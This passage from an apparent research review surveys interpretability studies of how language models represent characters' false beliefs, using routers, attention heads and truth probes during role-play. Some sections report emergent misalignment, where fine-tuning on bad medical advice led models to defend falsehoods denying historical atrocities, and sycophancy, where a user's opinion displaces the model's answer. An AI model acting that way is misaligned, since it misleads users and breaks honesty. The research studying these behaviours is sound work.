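| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

In Qwen2.5-14B, the result was almost the same (0.94) when the prompts used materials instead of colours. The value slot therefore seems to store "blue" or "red" in a general format, without a label for whose view the colour belongs to.

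From the model's state at the colour word, a simple classifier could tell perfectly whether the word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. But the directions that set the answer's colour don't depend on this distinction. As in Shih and colleagues' work on rumours, information that an experimenter can read from a state doesn't necessarily control the answer.

### Separate routers for belief and reality

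If the slot doesn't separate belief from reality, something else in the model must, so Steele and colleagues looked at the last token of the question, where the model has to select a colour.

Suppose the prompt says that Anna believes the cup is blue but the cup is really red, and ends with "The cup is". The model usually answers "red". The experimenters copied in a few directions from a different prompt, about a belief that some other object is, say, green. The answer would change to "green" if these directions carried a colour, or to "blue", as Anna believes, if they carried the choice to answer from a belief.

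In every case, the answer became the believed colour of the original object rather than the colour from the other prompt. Conversely, directions copied from a statement about reality made the model answer a question about Anna with the cup's real colour, again in every case. Steele and colleagues call these directions routers because they select which view the model answers from.

The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the intended effect, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The two sets of directions are also nearly perpendicular.

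A swap creates a state the model might never produce on its own, so a router found this way could be an artefact of the search. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed each router from ordinary runs, without copying anything from another prompt.

| Model | Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | What Anna thinks | 95.6% | 0% |
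| OLMo-2-7B | What is true | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What Anna thinks | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What is true | 77% | 2% |

Removing random directions, or the router for the other kind of question, made little difference. The results for OLMo-2 are especially convincing because the model was nearly always right beforehand. Without the belief router, its answers shifted towards the cup's real colour rather than becoming random.

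Models also tend to answer from reality when a question names no perspective. They completed "The cup is" with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. A similar tendency appears with nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks that Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B usually gave the real colour and gave Ben's mistaken colour only 9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two. The assistant version scored 94%. The base version could do the task but needed prompting, since it reached 100% when the prompt guided it through the reasoning.

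This default suggests that a model could remember Anna's belief and represent it correctly, yet still answer wrongly about it. If the model fails to select her view, it will probably answer from reality. Nguyen and Salim's models may have failed this way, since they often checked whether a claim was true when asked whether the user believed it, but nobody measured the routers in those models.

### Fiction, time and hypothetical statements

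A cup can have a different colour in a painting or in the past, as well as in a character's beliefs. In the companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether these contexts share a router, mostly using models with about 3 billion parameters.

The researchers trained eight directions to control the answer in one context, such as a hypothetical statement, and applied them to other contexts, including beliefs and the past. Random directions changed 28% to 38% of answers, so they again measured transfer on a scale where random directions score 0. Average scores were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. All three passed the threshold of 0.7 set in advance, two of them narrowly. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

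Beliefs were no more separate from hypothetical statements than other contexts were. This is somewhat surprising, because philosophers and linguists often treat belief reports as a special case. For example, Anna can believe that Mark Twain wrote a book without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although they were the same person. The study didn't test such sentences, so it shows that models select beliefs in much the same way as other contexts, but not that they handle beliefs correctly in every respect.

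The number of routers a model has seems to depend partly on which contexts an experimenter compares. Steele and colleagues found separate routers for "used to believe" and "believes", and neither affected the other's questions, even though both contexts involve belief. A search for what distinguishes two contexts will pick out whatever differs between them, which here is the tense. The two contexts still shared a value slot, with a transfer of at least 0.90.

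The companion paper also separates the value a model reports from the value it reasons with. In its test, the prompt gives an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to one person and red and brown objects to another. The model must name either the colour or the recipient. The table shows how often a swap changed each answer.

| Model | Directions trained to change | Colour changed | Recipient changed |
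|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | The colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | The recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | The colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | The recipient | 29% | 100% |

After the first swap, Qwen output a new colour but still assigned the object to the person who should have received the old colour. The separation is less clean in Falcon3, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule well enough to be tested.

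If beliefs work the same way, a model could say that Anna thinks the tower is in Rome and still plan her trip to Paris. That would fit Zhang's finding that role-playing models often reveal secrets even though, when asked directly, they correctly say the character couldn't know them. But the sorting task involved no character or false belief, so it shows only that what a model reports can differ from what it uses to reason.

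### What the colour experiments leave out

Steele and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The belief experiments cover models of only 7 and 14 billion parameters and use a small set of sentence templates. The base models needed a few example answers in the prompt before they could reliably separate belief from reality. Qwen2.5-7B met the accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of items, although the 14B version met them on all five. One control also failed in Qwen. Copying belief directions into a question already about a belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers, which suggests the copied states were slightly unnatural.

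The cup example has a more basic limit when applied to Anna and the Eiffel Tower. As with Sally's marble, the routers select between two colours that are both in the text, and no stored fact competes with them.

When a model recalls "Paris" from its weights, the city might enter the same value slot, and the belief router could then exclude it as easily as it excludes "red". But fact-recalling heads like those Chughtai and colleagues found might also raise the score of "Paris" through a path that the routers don't control. This could lower the probability of "Rome" even when the router has correctly selected Anna's belief.

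### Belief heads and stored facts

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, did study real facts that the prompt doesn't state. Mechanist is an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models, and one of its projects was about beliefs. It built a set of 227 facts about colours, geography, mathematics, the classification of living things and the world in general, each paired with a false alternative. A model answers three kinds of question about each:

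- **World knowledge:** The prompt asks for the fact and mentions no belief.
- **Personal belief:** The prompt says that James believes the false alternative, then asks what is the case "in reality".
- **Attributed belief:** The prompt says the same about James, then asks what he thinks.

The name "personal belief" is confusing because the question is about reality, or what the model itself takes to be true. In other versions of the prompt, the believer is Mary or "I". Open models are scored as correct if they give the right answer a higher probability than the alternative, so guessing would score 50%.

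| Model | World knowledge | Reality, after a false belief | What the believer thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 88.1% | 85.2% | 46.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 92.5% | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 96.0% | 99.4% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 93.0% | 76.6% | 72.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 94.3% | 98.7% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.2% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.2% | 100% | 96.9% |

A wrong answer in the last column means the model gave the truth instead of the believer's false belief. Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B made this error on more than a fifth of the questions, but they almost never gave the false belief when asked about reality. The smaller Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B often made both errors. This fits the expectation, based on flat false statements, that larger models rely more on stored facts, although Qwen2.5-3B made few errors of either kind.

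Wang and colleagues also tested three closed models, using only facts that the models reliably knew. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect on questions about reality but scored 49%, 55% and 69% on questions about what the believer thinks. This looks like severe contamination, and it conflicts with the results from KaBLE, where newer models confirmed 95% of false third-person beliefs. But Wang and colleagues describe these as multiple-choice stress tests, so the low scores may partly reflect questions designed to mislead. The scores also aren't comparable with those of the open models.

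### Switching off heads

To find the attention heads responsible, Mechanist ranked heads by how strongly their weights affected each kind of answer, then set the output of the highest-ranked ones to zero.

In Pythia-1B, switching off one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on questions about what the believer thinks from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on reality questions stayed at 71%. Switching off three heads in later layers reduced accuracy on reality questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about what the believer thinks to 100%. The model's general ability to predict text barely changed in either case, and switching off random heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have separate heads for attributed and personal beliefs.

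The rise to 100% is the most informative result for Anna's case. With all its heads active, Pythia-1B gave the truth instead of the believer's view on roughly one question in six, and turning off three heads eliminated this error. The heads that help the model answer correctly about reality therefore also cause its errors about James, which is causal evidence that the two kinds of answer compete.

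However, these heads may affect copying from the prompt rather than track beliefs. The prompt says that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asks where James thinks it is, so the model can answer by copying. A head that helps with copying would be essential for this question and useless for the one about reality. Switching off heads that oppose copying, like those Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2, would make the model answer both questions with the city in the prompt. Switching off the three later heads had nearly this effect.

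The location of some heads adds to this doubt. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, the head that matters most for attributed beliefs is in the first layer, where the input is still individual tokens that have not been combined. A head there can respond to words like "James" and "thinks", but the model is unlikely to work out who believes what that early. The order in which the abilities develop during training is also compatible with copying, because a model needs knowledge of the world to resist a false city in the prompt but not to copy it. Pythia-1B became good at questions about believers within 2,000 training steps, while its accuracy on reality after a false belief improved slowly over the rest of training.

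One could decide between these explanations by switching off the same heads after a statement that mentions no believer, such as "The final is held in Los Angeles". If the effects were similar, the heads would have more to do with copying than with belief.

### Supplying a router from outside

Mechanist also used the heads to improve answers. It trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to recognise which of the three kinds of question the prompt was asking, then amplified the heads for that kind of question:

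amplification = 1 + p × (maximum − 1)

Here p is the classifier's probability that the question is of that kind. If the classifier was confident that the question was only about world knowledge, it changed nothing.

On 149 new facts from fields including chemistry, astronomy and medicine, this amplification raised overall accuracy by 15.3 percentage points for Pythia-410M, 8.8 for Pythia-1B and 3.5 for Pythia-2.8B. Telling the models in the prompt whether to answer from reality or from the belief raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points. In one example, a user believes hydrogen has atomic number 3 and asks the model what the user thinks its atomic number is. The unmodified model answered 1, the true value, and the amplified model answered 3.

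The classifier does roughly the same job from outside the model as Steele and colleagues' routers do inside it. The gains suggest that some errors occur because information about the kind of question is present in the model's state but doesn't affect the answer enough. But the classifier could succeed just by detecting phrases like "in reality" or "thinks", so its success doesn't show that these small models have a router.

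### How far the evidence reaches

In the *Mechanist* items, the truth can only come from the weights, so a character's belief competes with the model's stored knowledge, as it doesn't in the colour studies. But the items test only asserted beliefs, and the experiments on attention heads involve models of at most 7 billion parameters. The open models' scores also cover every item, including the 4% to 12% on which a model didn't prefer the true answer even without a false belief in the prompt. Pythia can't have stored the fact in the World Cup example, because the model dates from 2023 and FIFA chose the venue for the final in 2024.

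The most important omission is a control with imaginary entities. Suppose the prompt said that James believes an invented tournament is in Los Angeles. If Pythia-1B still preferred New Jersey in one case out of six, the cause couldn't be a stored fact about the tournament. The control would also help to interpret the head in layer 4. Without that head, the model preferred the true location in about two-thirds of cases when asked what the believer thinks. With an invented tournament, it should show no particular preference for either place.

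Two studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, used similar interventions on the opposite error, in which a person's opinion changes the model's answer about the world. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) copied a model's state at a late layer from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, which suppressed the sycophantic answer, and copying in the other direction induced one. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), patching ten heads in Mistral-7B reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 18.6%, and adding more heads made little further difference. These experiments show that a stated opinion can displace an answer the model would otherwise give. Neither study tested the model's answers about what the user believes, so they can't show whether the model's own answer displaces the opinion.

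In their attention experiment, Nguyen and Salim asked about belief in claims that are false in the real world. But they reduced attention to the claim in every layer at once, so the experiment doesn't identify a particular router or head.

A more direct test would apply Steele and colleagues' method to stored facts. The prompt would say only that Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the experimenter would remove the belief router while the model answers about her. A change from "Rome" to "Paris" would suggest that the routers also govern recalled facts. If the answer stayed "Rome", the routers might select only among values that the prompt supplies. The Velden Tower control, run with the router intact, would measure any contamination that remains when the model has selected Anna's view.

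## Whether the model's own representation of truth moves during role-play

A model speaking as Anna can say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome whether or not it still represents that claim as false internally, so researchers use truth probes to examine its internal state. Unlike the swaps in the colour experiments, a probe reads this state without changing it.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. They run the model on many statements of both kinds, save the residual stream at the last token of each, and fit a weight to every number in it:

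score = w · h + b

Here h is the saved residual stream, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Fitting sets w and b so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. The weights define a direction in the model's internal state, and a statement's score depends on how far its h lies along that direction.

Researchers can then score a new statement with and without a role. If "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" scores equally low both ways, playing Anna has changed the model's words but not the statement's score. If "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" scores lower during the role, that could be a sign of suppression.

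### Fifteen characters from history

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran this kind of test on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main parts on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Ten of their 15 characters are real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides. The other five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer. Historical characters suit the question because their mistakes are on record and a modern model has usually learned the corrections.

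Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each character. Four kinds matter most here:

- **Believed falsehoods** are false today, but the character would probably have accepted them. Darwin's include "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".
- **Matched falsehoods** are false claims on similar topics that the character would also have rejected.
- **Accepted truths** are true today, and the character would have agreed.
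- **Rejected truths** are true today, but the character would have denied them. Germ theory is one for a character who lived before the 1850s.

Falsehoods that a character believes and matched falsehoods that the character doesn't believe are equally false, so a probe that responds only to truth should give both the same reading. If playing the role makes the readings differ, the character's point of view must have affected them somehow.

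The researchers gave the model a character in four ways:

1. A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
2. Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life appeared in the prompt, without the character's name.
3. The model was fine-tuned on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.
4. Open Character Training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer replies that fit the description, then to describe itself as the character.

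The comparison case was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. The examples here were bad medical advice.

Llama identified as the character in 100% of its answers to questions about its name, era and so on with the system prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning on in-character answers, and only 50.4% with 32 biographical questions and answers. A failure to take on the role therefore can't explain a small change in the probe's reading under the system prompt or after fine-tuning.

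Raw scores from different models aren't comparable, so Sturgeon and colleagues put them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On the calibrated scale, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. A statement's lift is the change in its calibrated score after training.

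### How far the false claims moved

Two further tests measured how firmly the models held to false claims. In the first, the experimenters wrote a claim into the conversation as the model's own reply, then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, run in a separate conversation, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model stood by the claim in the first test and reasoned from it in the second. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

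| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are about believed falsehoods. The probe result in the last row is about false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. In that model, the probe result for ordinary false statements hardly changed (+0.01).

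The +0.124 is how much believed falsehoods rose relative to matched ones at layer 30 of the model's 80, so it isn't quite comparable with the other two numbers. At layer 56 the relative rise was +0.201, compared with −0.029 for the models trained on in-character answers. Open Character Training therefore moves the reading further than ordinary fine-tuning, but the table can't be used to compare it with bad medical advice.

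Because more training might explain some of the differences, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples as the misaligned models. With 7,049 examples, Llama's probe reading rose by 0.17 for falsehoods Lovelace believed, compared with 0.44 for false claims about historical evil in the misaligned Llama model. The Lovelace model still stood by only 3.3% of her false beliefs. Evidently, the probe reading can rise a fair amount without the model becoming any firmer about a claim.

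The misaligned models stood by false claims at high rates in all 13 categories tested, even for plain factual errors, whose probe scores had barely changed. Standing by a claim may therefore reflect a general tendency not to back down. But the misaligned Llama model defended true statements only 35% of the time, so that tendency isn't the whole explanation.

### Scoring higher but still reading as false

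All four ways of giving the model a character raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed relative to matched falsehoods. With the original model's probe at layer 56, the gap in raw scores was 0.86 for the system prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning on in-character answers, and it was positive for every character. However, the individual changes suggest that the model had not come to accept what Darwin accepted. The table gives raw changes at layer 30.

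| Statements | System prompt | 300 in-character answers |
|---|---|---|
| Believed falsehoods | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| Matched falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Accepted truths | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Modern truths the character couldn't have known | −1.73 | −1.18 |
| Simple truths of any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.11 |

Every kind of statement scored lower in the role, obvious falsehoods as well as simple truths, so the general fall can't mean that the model had started to doubt things. A change of prompt or chat format can shift all the scores at once. Without a role, believed falsehoods and matched ones had nearly the same scores (−1.10 and −0.97), far below accepted truths (+0.41). In the role, believed falsehoods scored higher than matched ones because they fell least.

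After Llama was fine-tuned on in-character answers, believed falsehoods scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale and accepted truths scored 0.86. The believed falsehoods were still slightly on the false side of the midpoint. Their score had risen by 0.05, from about 0.38, so even before fine-tuning the probe placed them above the simple falsehoods that define 0.

The role brought truths and believed falsehoods closer together. After fine-tuning, the raw scores of accepted truths fell by 0.93 more than those of believed falsehoods. The gap between them had been 1.51, if those scores come from the same layer. The effect is more noticeable in the raw scores than in the lift, which "little change" describes fairly.

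### What the character defends

Models trained on in-character answers stood by 64.9% of accepted truths, 14.2% of believed falsehoods and 0.5% of matched falsehoods. The character would have been confident about both the accepted truths and the believed falsehoods, yet the models gave up the believed falsehoods far more often. They often did so while still speaking in character, so simply dropping the role doesn't explain the difference.

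This looks like contamination, because the model's stored facts seem to change what the character will defend. The size of the effect is uncertain without invented claims for comparison, since stored facts may also have strengthened the defence of accepted truths, as they may have for true beliefs in KaBLE.

Probe scores were somewhat correlated with behaviour for individual statements. A believed falsehood with a probe score one standard deviation below average had about a 7% chance of being defended, compared with 27% for one equally far above average. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. It remained when the researchers used the change in a statement's score instead of the score itself, so it doesn't come only from some statements already being more plausible.

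The reasoning test resembles the task of a simulated learner. Llama reasoned from the character's false belief about a third of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 70% of the time after Open Character Training. Open Character Training therefore makes the character more consistent, but the model represents the character's mistakes somewhat less clearly as mistakes.

### Truth, plausibility and endorsement

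A truth probe finds whatever separates its true training statements from its false ones, which may not be truth itself. True statements tend to be more plausible, more common in text and more coherent with what surrounds them. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track such a property. Superseded theories make the problem worse because they are plausible falsehoods, and many old books present them as true.

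*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that common probes often gave confident verdicts of "true" or "false" on statements that were neither. A confident probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored a fact about the claim.

To test whether the truth probe detects what the character would endorse, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate falsehoods the character believes from matched falsehoods it doesn't. The second probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). The model's state therefore contains information about what the character would accept, largely separate from what the truth probe measures. This makes it unlikely that the truth probe's scores reflect endorsement, but they could still reflect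 how plausible a statement is.

### Text that should not matter

A role also adds text to the prompt, which can change a probe's score for no good reason. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using questions such as which month has the shortest period of daylight in New York. The prompt gave relevant premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, followed by an answer for the probe to score.

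In Llama 2 7B, one probe gave right answers an average score of 0.50 without premises and 0.78 with them. Wrong answers fell to 0.24 when the premises contradicted them. A truth probe should respond to premises this way, but the scores changed by about as much when the researchers replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences. Probes trained on examples that included premises did better. For these probes, random characters had roughly half the effect of real premises, and unrelated sentences had somewhat more than half.

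The probe in the role-play study was trained on bare statements, so it is more like the worse of these two kinds. Comparing falsehoods the character believes with matched falsehoods in the same prompt removes a shift only if it affects both equally.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested for this by replacing the character's biography with other text. In Llama, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.88 with the right biography, 0.67 with biographical facts about the other characters, and 0.33 to 0.36 with encyclopedia facts about unrelated subjects. Only a small part of Llama's gap therefore depends on which character the model is playing. In Qwen, the right biography was the only text that raised believed falsehoods.

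The choice of layer matters as well. When the researchers tested their probe, which was trained on plain text, on statements in chat format, it scored a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56 of Llama, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The raw changes and the tests with other biographies come from layer 30, so they deserve less confidence than the results at layer 56. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that probes at some early layers worked almost perfectly on simple facts but mixed up true and false on sentences with "not".

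### When the truth direction turns

Fine-tuning can also change the direction that separates true from false statements, so a probe trained before fine-tuning no longer matches it. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and compared its direction with the original probe's.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Cosine with the original truth direction |
|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 0.97 at layer 30, 0.82 at layer 56 |
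| Bad medical advice | 0.58 at layer 56 |
| Open Character Training | 0.40 at layer 56 |

Ordinary fine-tuning rotated the truth direction least, so its small lift probably isn't an artefact of a badly aligned probe. For the misaligned model, the researchers repeated the measurement with the original probe and scale. The lift for claims denying historical atrocities grew from +0.29 to +0.48, so the new probe hadn't created that lift.

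The result for Open Character Training is less stable. Believed falsehoods gained 0.201 relative to matched falsehoods with the new probe, but only 0.04 with the original. When the researchers kept the original direction and reset the 0 and 1 points for the trained model, the gain was 0.39. They therefore attribute the low figure to the old scale rather than the old direction. When they removed the direction that separates believed from matched falsehoods, 61% of the gain remained. The measured gains are all positive but differ by up to a factor of about ten, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

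A prompt can rotate the truth direction without any training. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, took the difference between a model's internal states when it was about to give a true answer and a false one, then measured how much added context rotated this difference. Across four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, context that contradicted stored knowledge rotated the difference more than context that agreed with that knowledge. Context also usually increased the distance between the two states.

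This matters for suppression because a fixed probe sees only the part of the difference that lies along its own direction:

separation the probe sees = actual separation × cos(angle of rotation)

If a role rotated the difference between the model's representations of true and false statements by 60 degrees, the probe would measure half the original separation, even though the representations were as far apart as before. A researcher could mistake this for a weakening of the stored fact.

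### Roles that reverse the reading

Some newer experiments found much larger changes from prompts alone. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed role-play conversations to Gemma 3 27B. In one, the model's character praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions and took a reading at both possible answers.

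By the end of the conversation, the probe scored false answers about chakras above true ones, while its scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The researchers had also trained the probe on prompts telling the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracked only the expected answer should have failed during training.

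In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing rather than a change in knowledge. The fact is still in the weights, since the reading can return. But a fact can be suppressed even if it is weakened only temporarily, and a reading that reverses for as long as the role lasts would be a strong case of suppression.

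Unlike the tests with historical characters, the conversations build up over many turns, and the model's apparent replies support the false view. The probe also reads an answer that the model appears to have given, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mainly scored statements presented by the user, though they report that placing the statements in the model's own turn made no significant difference. Whether a model is conscious is an open question, so the chakra questions are a better example of stored facts.

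Even a one-line role can affect a probe's ratings of truth. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Their probes, trained on uncontroversial statements without a role, gave ratings of controversial statements that leaned towards the assigned side. This fits the finding that historical roles favour claims their characters would accept, though many political claims are less settled than the existence of the aether.

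Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show that how well a truth probe works in Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that played Darwin, depends on the type of role. Probes trained on facts about the world also identified statements that are true within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. But they could barely separate true from false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together still could, so the distinction remained in the model's internal state.

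### What this means for suppression

Truths that a character would have rejected provide the most direct test. If playing Darwin suppressed modern knowledge, the model's representation of facts he would have denied should move further toward false than its representation of facts he would have accepted. At layer 30, Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference between rejected and accepted truths with a system prompt, a biography or training on in-character answers. At layer 56, rejected truths moved only 0.039 further toward false than accepted ones after that training. These comparisons are weaker than the one between falsehoods because the researchers couldn't match the topics as closely.

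Open Character Training gave a different result. In Llama, probe scores fell by 0.146 more for rejected truths than for accepted ones, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. The difference in probe scores doesn't hold up with the original model's probe, but together with the change in behaviour it suggests some suppression. In Qwen, the difference in probe scores was only 0.036.

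In ordinary role-play, then, the stored fact mostly seems to remain intact while the character speaks. The main exception is long conversations that push the model into a false view. Both conclusions are based on whether a model represents a claim as true when someone presents it, which is a different task from recalling the fact unprompted. A model playing Anna could represent "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true when it reads that sentence, but recall "Paris" only weakly while writing her line about Rome.

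What a probe measures may also not affect the model's answer. Schouten and colleagues found that moving a premise along the truth direction in Llama 2 13B changed, by up to about ten percentage points, the scores of conclusions that depended on it. But Ying and colleagues found that pushing Llama 3.3 70B along its most general truth direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing it along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. A general truth probe may therefore measure something that has little effect on whether the model answers "Rome" or "Paris".

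### Reporting a belief in the third person

All of these roles require the model to speak as someone. In a sentence like "Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the model only reads or writes about Anna. The routers that Steele and colleagues found would allow it to select her view without adopting it. No published experiment appears to have applied a truth probe trained on labelled facts to such sentences. Wang and colleagues studied false beliefs about real facts but didn't use truth probes.

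The closest precedent is an older experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, gave it film reviews followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. They then applied methods that look for a truth-like direction without labelled examples, but these picked out Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A plot of the model's internal states showed two main groups, one for each opinion, and within each group a smaller division by the review's real sentiment.

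This suggests that a reported opinion can be more prominent in a model's state than the correct answer, without erasing it. But the methods pick up whatever is most prominent, and they also picked up the random words "Banana" and "Shed". The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, so her opinion could reasonably count as evidence. The right answer came from the review in the prompt rather than from a stored fact.

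Results from Lampinen and colleagues hint that reports about other people would have less effect than role-play. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, its readings on questions about the topic barely changed. A story about Anna's mistake might also barely change the reading for "Paris", though the experiment didn't test characters with false beliefs.

A high or low score on the sentence about Anna would be hard to interpret, because its last word, "Rome", completes both a false claim about the tower and a true report of her belief. An experimenter could instead score "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" when it follows that sentence and when it follows the one about Anna's poster of the tower, which serves as the baseline. A lower score after the belief would suggest suppression, if the experimenter had trained the probe on statements preceded by irrelevant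 text and checked whether the truth direction had turned.

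## Whether belief attribution runs through the model's own fact recall

Anyone who works out that Anna would fly to Italy probably also knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what people do with such knowledge while reasoning about someone who lacks it. Applied to language models, their accounts differ on whether a model recalls "Paris" when it answers a question about Anna and, if it does, what happens to that word.

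### How people might do it

Phillips and Norby's *Factive Theory of Mind* traces simulation theory to the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon. The theory holds that people use their own minds as a model of other minds. To predict what Anna will do, you pretend to believe that the tower is in Rome, plan a trip as you normally would, and attribute the plan to her instead of acting on it. Everything else you believe goes into the plan unless you set it aside. You make errors when you fail to set aside something Anna doesn't know.

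Leslie, Friedman and German proposed a different process in *Core Mechanisms in "Theory of Mind"* (2004). People assume by default that a belief is true, which it usually is, and must inhibit this default to attribute a false one. A three-year-old who says that Sally will look in the box may understand that people have beliefs but be unable to inhibit the default.

*PICTURE* (2026) similarly explains language models' errors as failures to inhibit responses to events that the character doesn't know about. To fix this, it has the model write out what the character doesn't know rather than hiding those events from the model. Hiding wouldn't work for Anna, because "Paris" is in the weights. But a model that writes "Anna doesn't know the tower is in Paris" adds "Paris" to its context, and words in the context become slightly more likely as answers.

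Phillips and Norby compare beliefs to maps. Let S be the set of things you take to be true, and O the set of beliefs you attribute to Anna.

| Ability | How the maps relate | What you can attribute to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| No theory of mind | O is identical to S | She thinks the tower is in Paris |
| Factive theory of mind | O can lack things that are in S, but can't contradict them | She doesn't know where the tower is |
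| Non-factive theory of mind | O can contain something that S contradicts | She thinks the tower is in Rome |

Phillips and Norby argue that theory of mind requires only tracking, which means updating O when Anna's view changes, and separation, which means keeping O apart from the map that guides your own actions. Holding something in O that contradicts S is a further ability. People also need it for counterfactual reasoning, so Phillips and Norby don't consider it specific to reasoning about minds. This fits Steele and colleagues' finding that language models select beliefs in much the same way as hypothetical statements.

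The accounts overlap. Phillips and Norby point out that simulation theory describes how people produce representations of other minds, whereas their own account is about what makes something such a representation. You could make Anna's map by copying your own and editing the copy. We have to strengthen each account to get different predictions. In what follows, simulation and inhibition mean that the stored fact becomes active whenever the model attributes a belief that contradicts it. Separate records means that once the model has recorded Anna's view, it answers from that record and the stored fact has no effect.

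### The difference in code

The modelling language memo makes the contrast precise. The two programs below adapt the example of the pencil in the candy box from *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. This one uses "knows":

```
tower: given(city, such_that=(city == {Paris}))
anna: knows(tower.city)
anna: chooses(dest, to_maximize=Pr[dest == country(tower.city)])
```

And this one uses "thinks":

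```
tower: given(city, such_that=(city == {Paris}))
anna: thinks[
    tower: given(city', such_that=(city' == {Rome}))
]
anna: chooses(dest, to_maximize=Pr[dest == country(tower.city')])
```

In the program with "knows", Anna's record is only a pointer to the observer's, so she flies to France. The program with "thinks" builds a new record, marked with a prime, and she flies to Italy. If we changed "Paris" to "Madrid" in the top line of each program, Anna would fly to Spain in the first but still to Italy in the second. In a language model, override would look like the program with "thinks".

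Both programs call the same function, `country`, to look up which country a city is in. Memo has no built-in geography, so a programmer has to supply this function in Python. Anna's separate record therefore contains only one city, rather than a copy of everything the observer knows. The step from Rome to Italy uses the observer's own knowledge.

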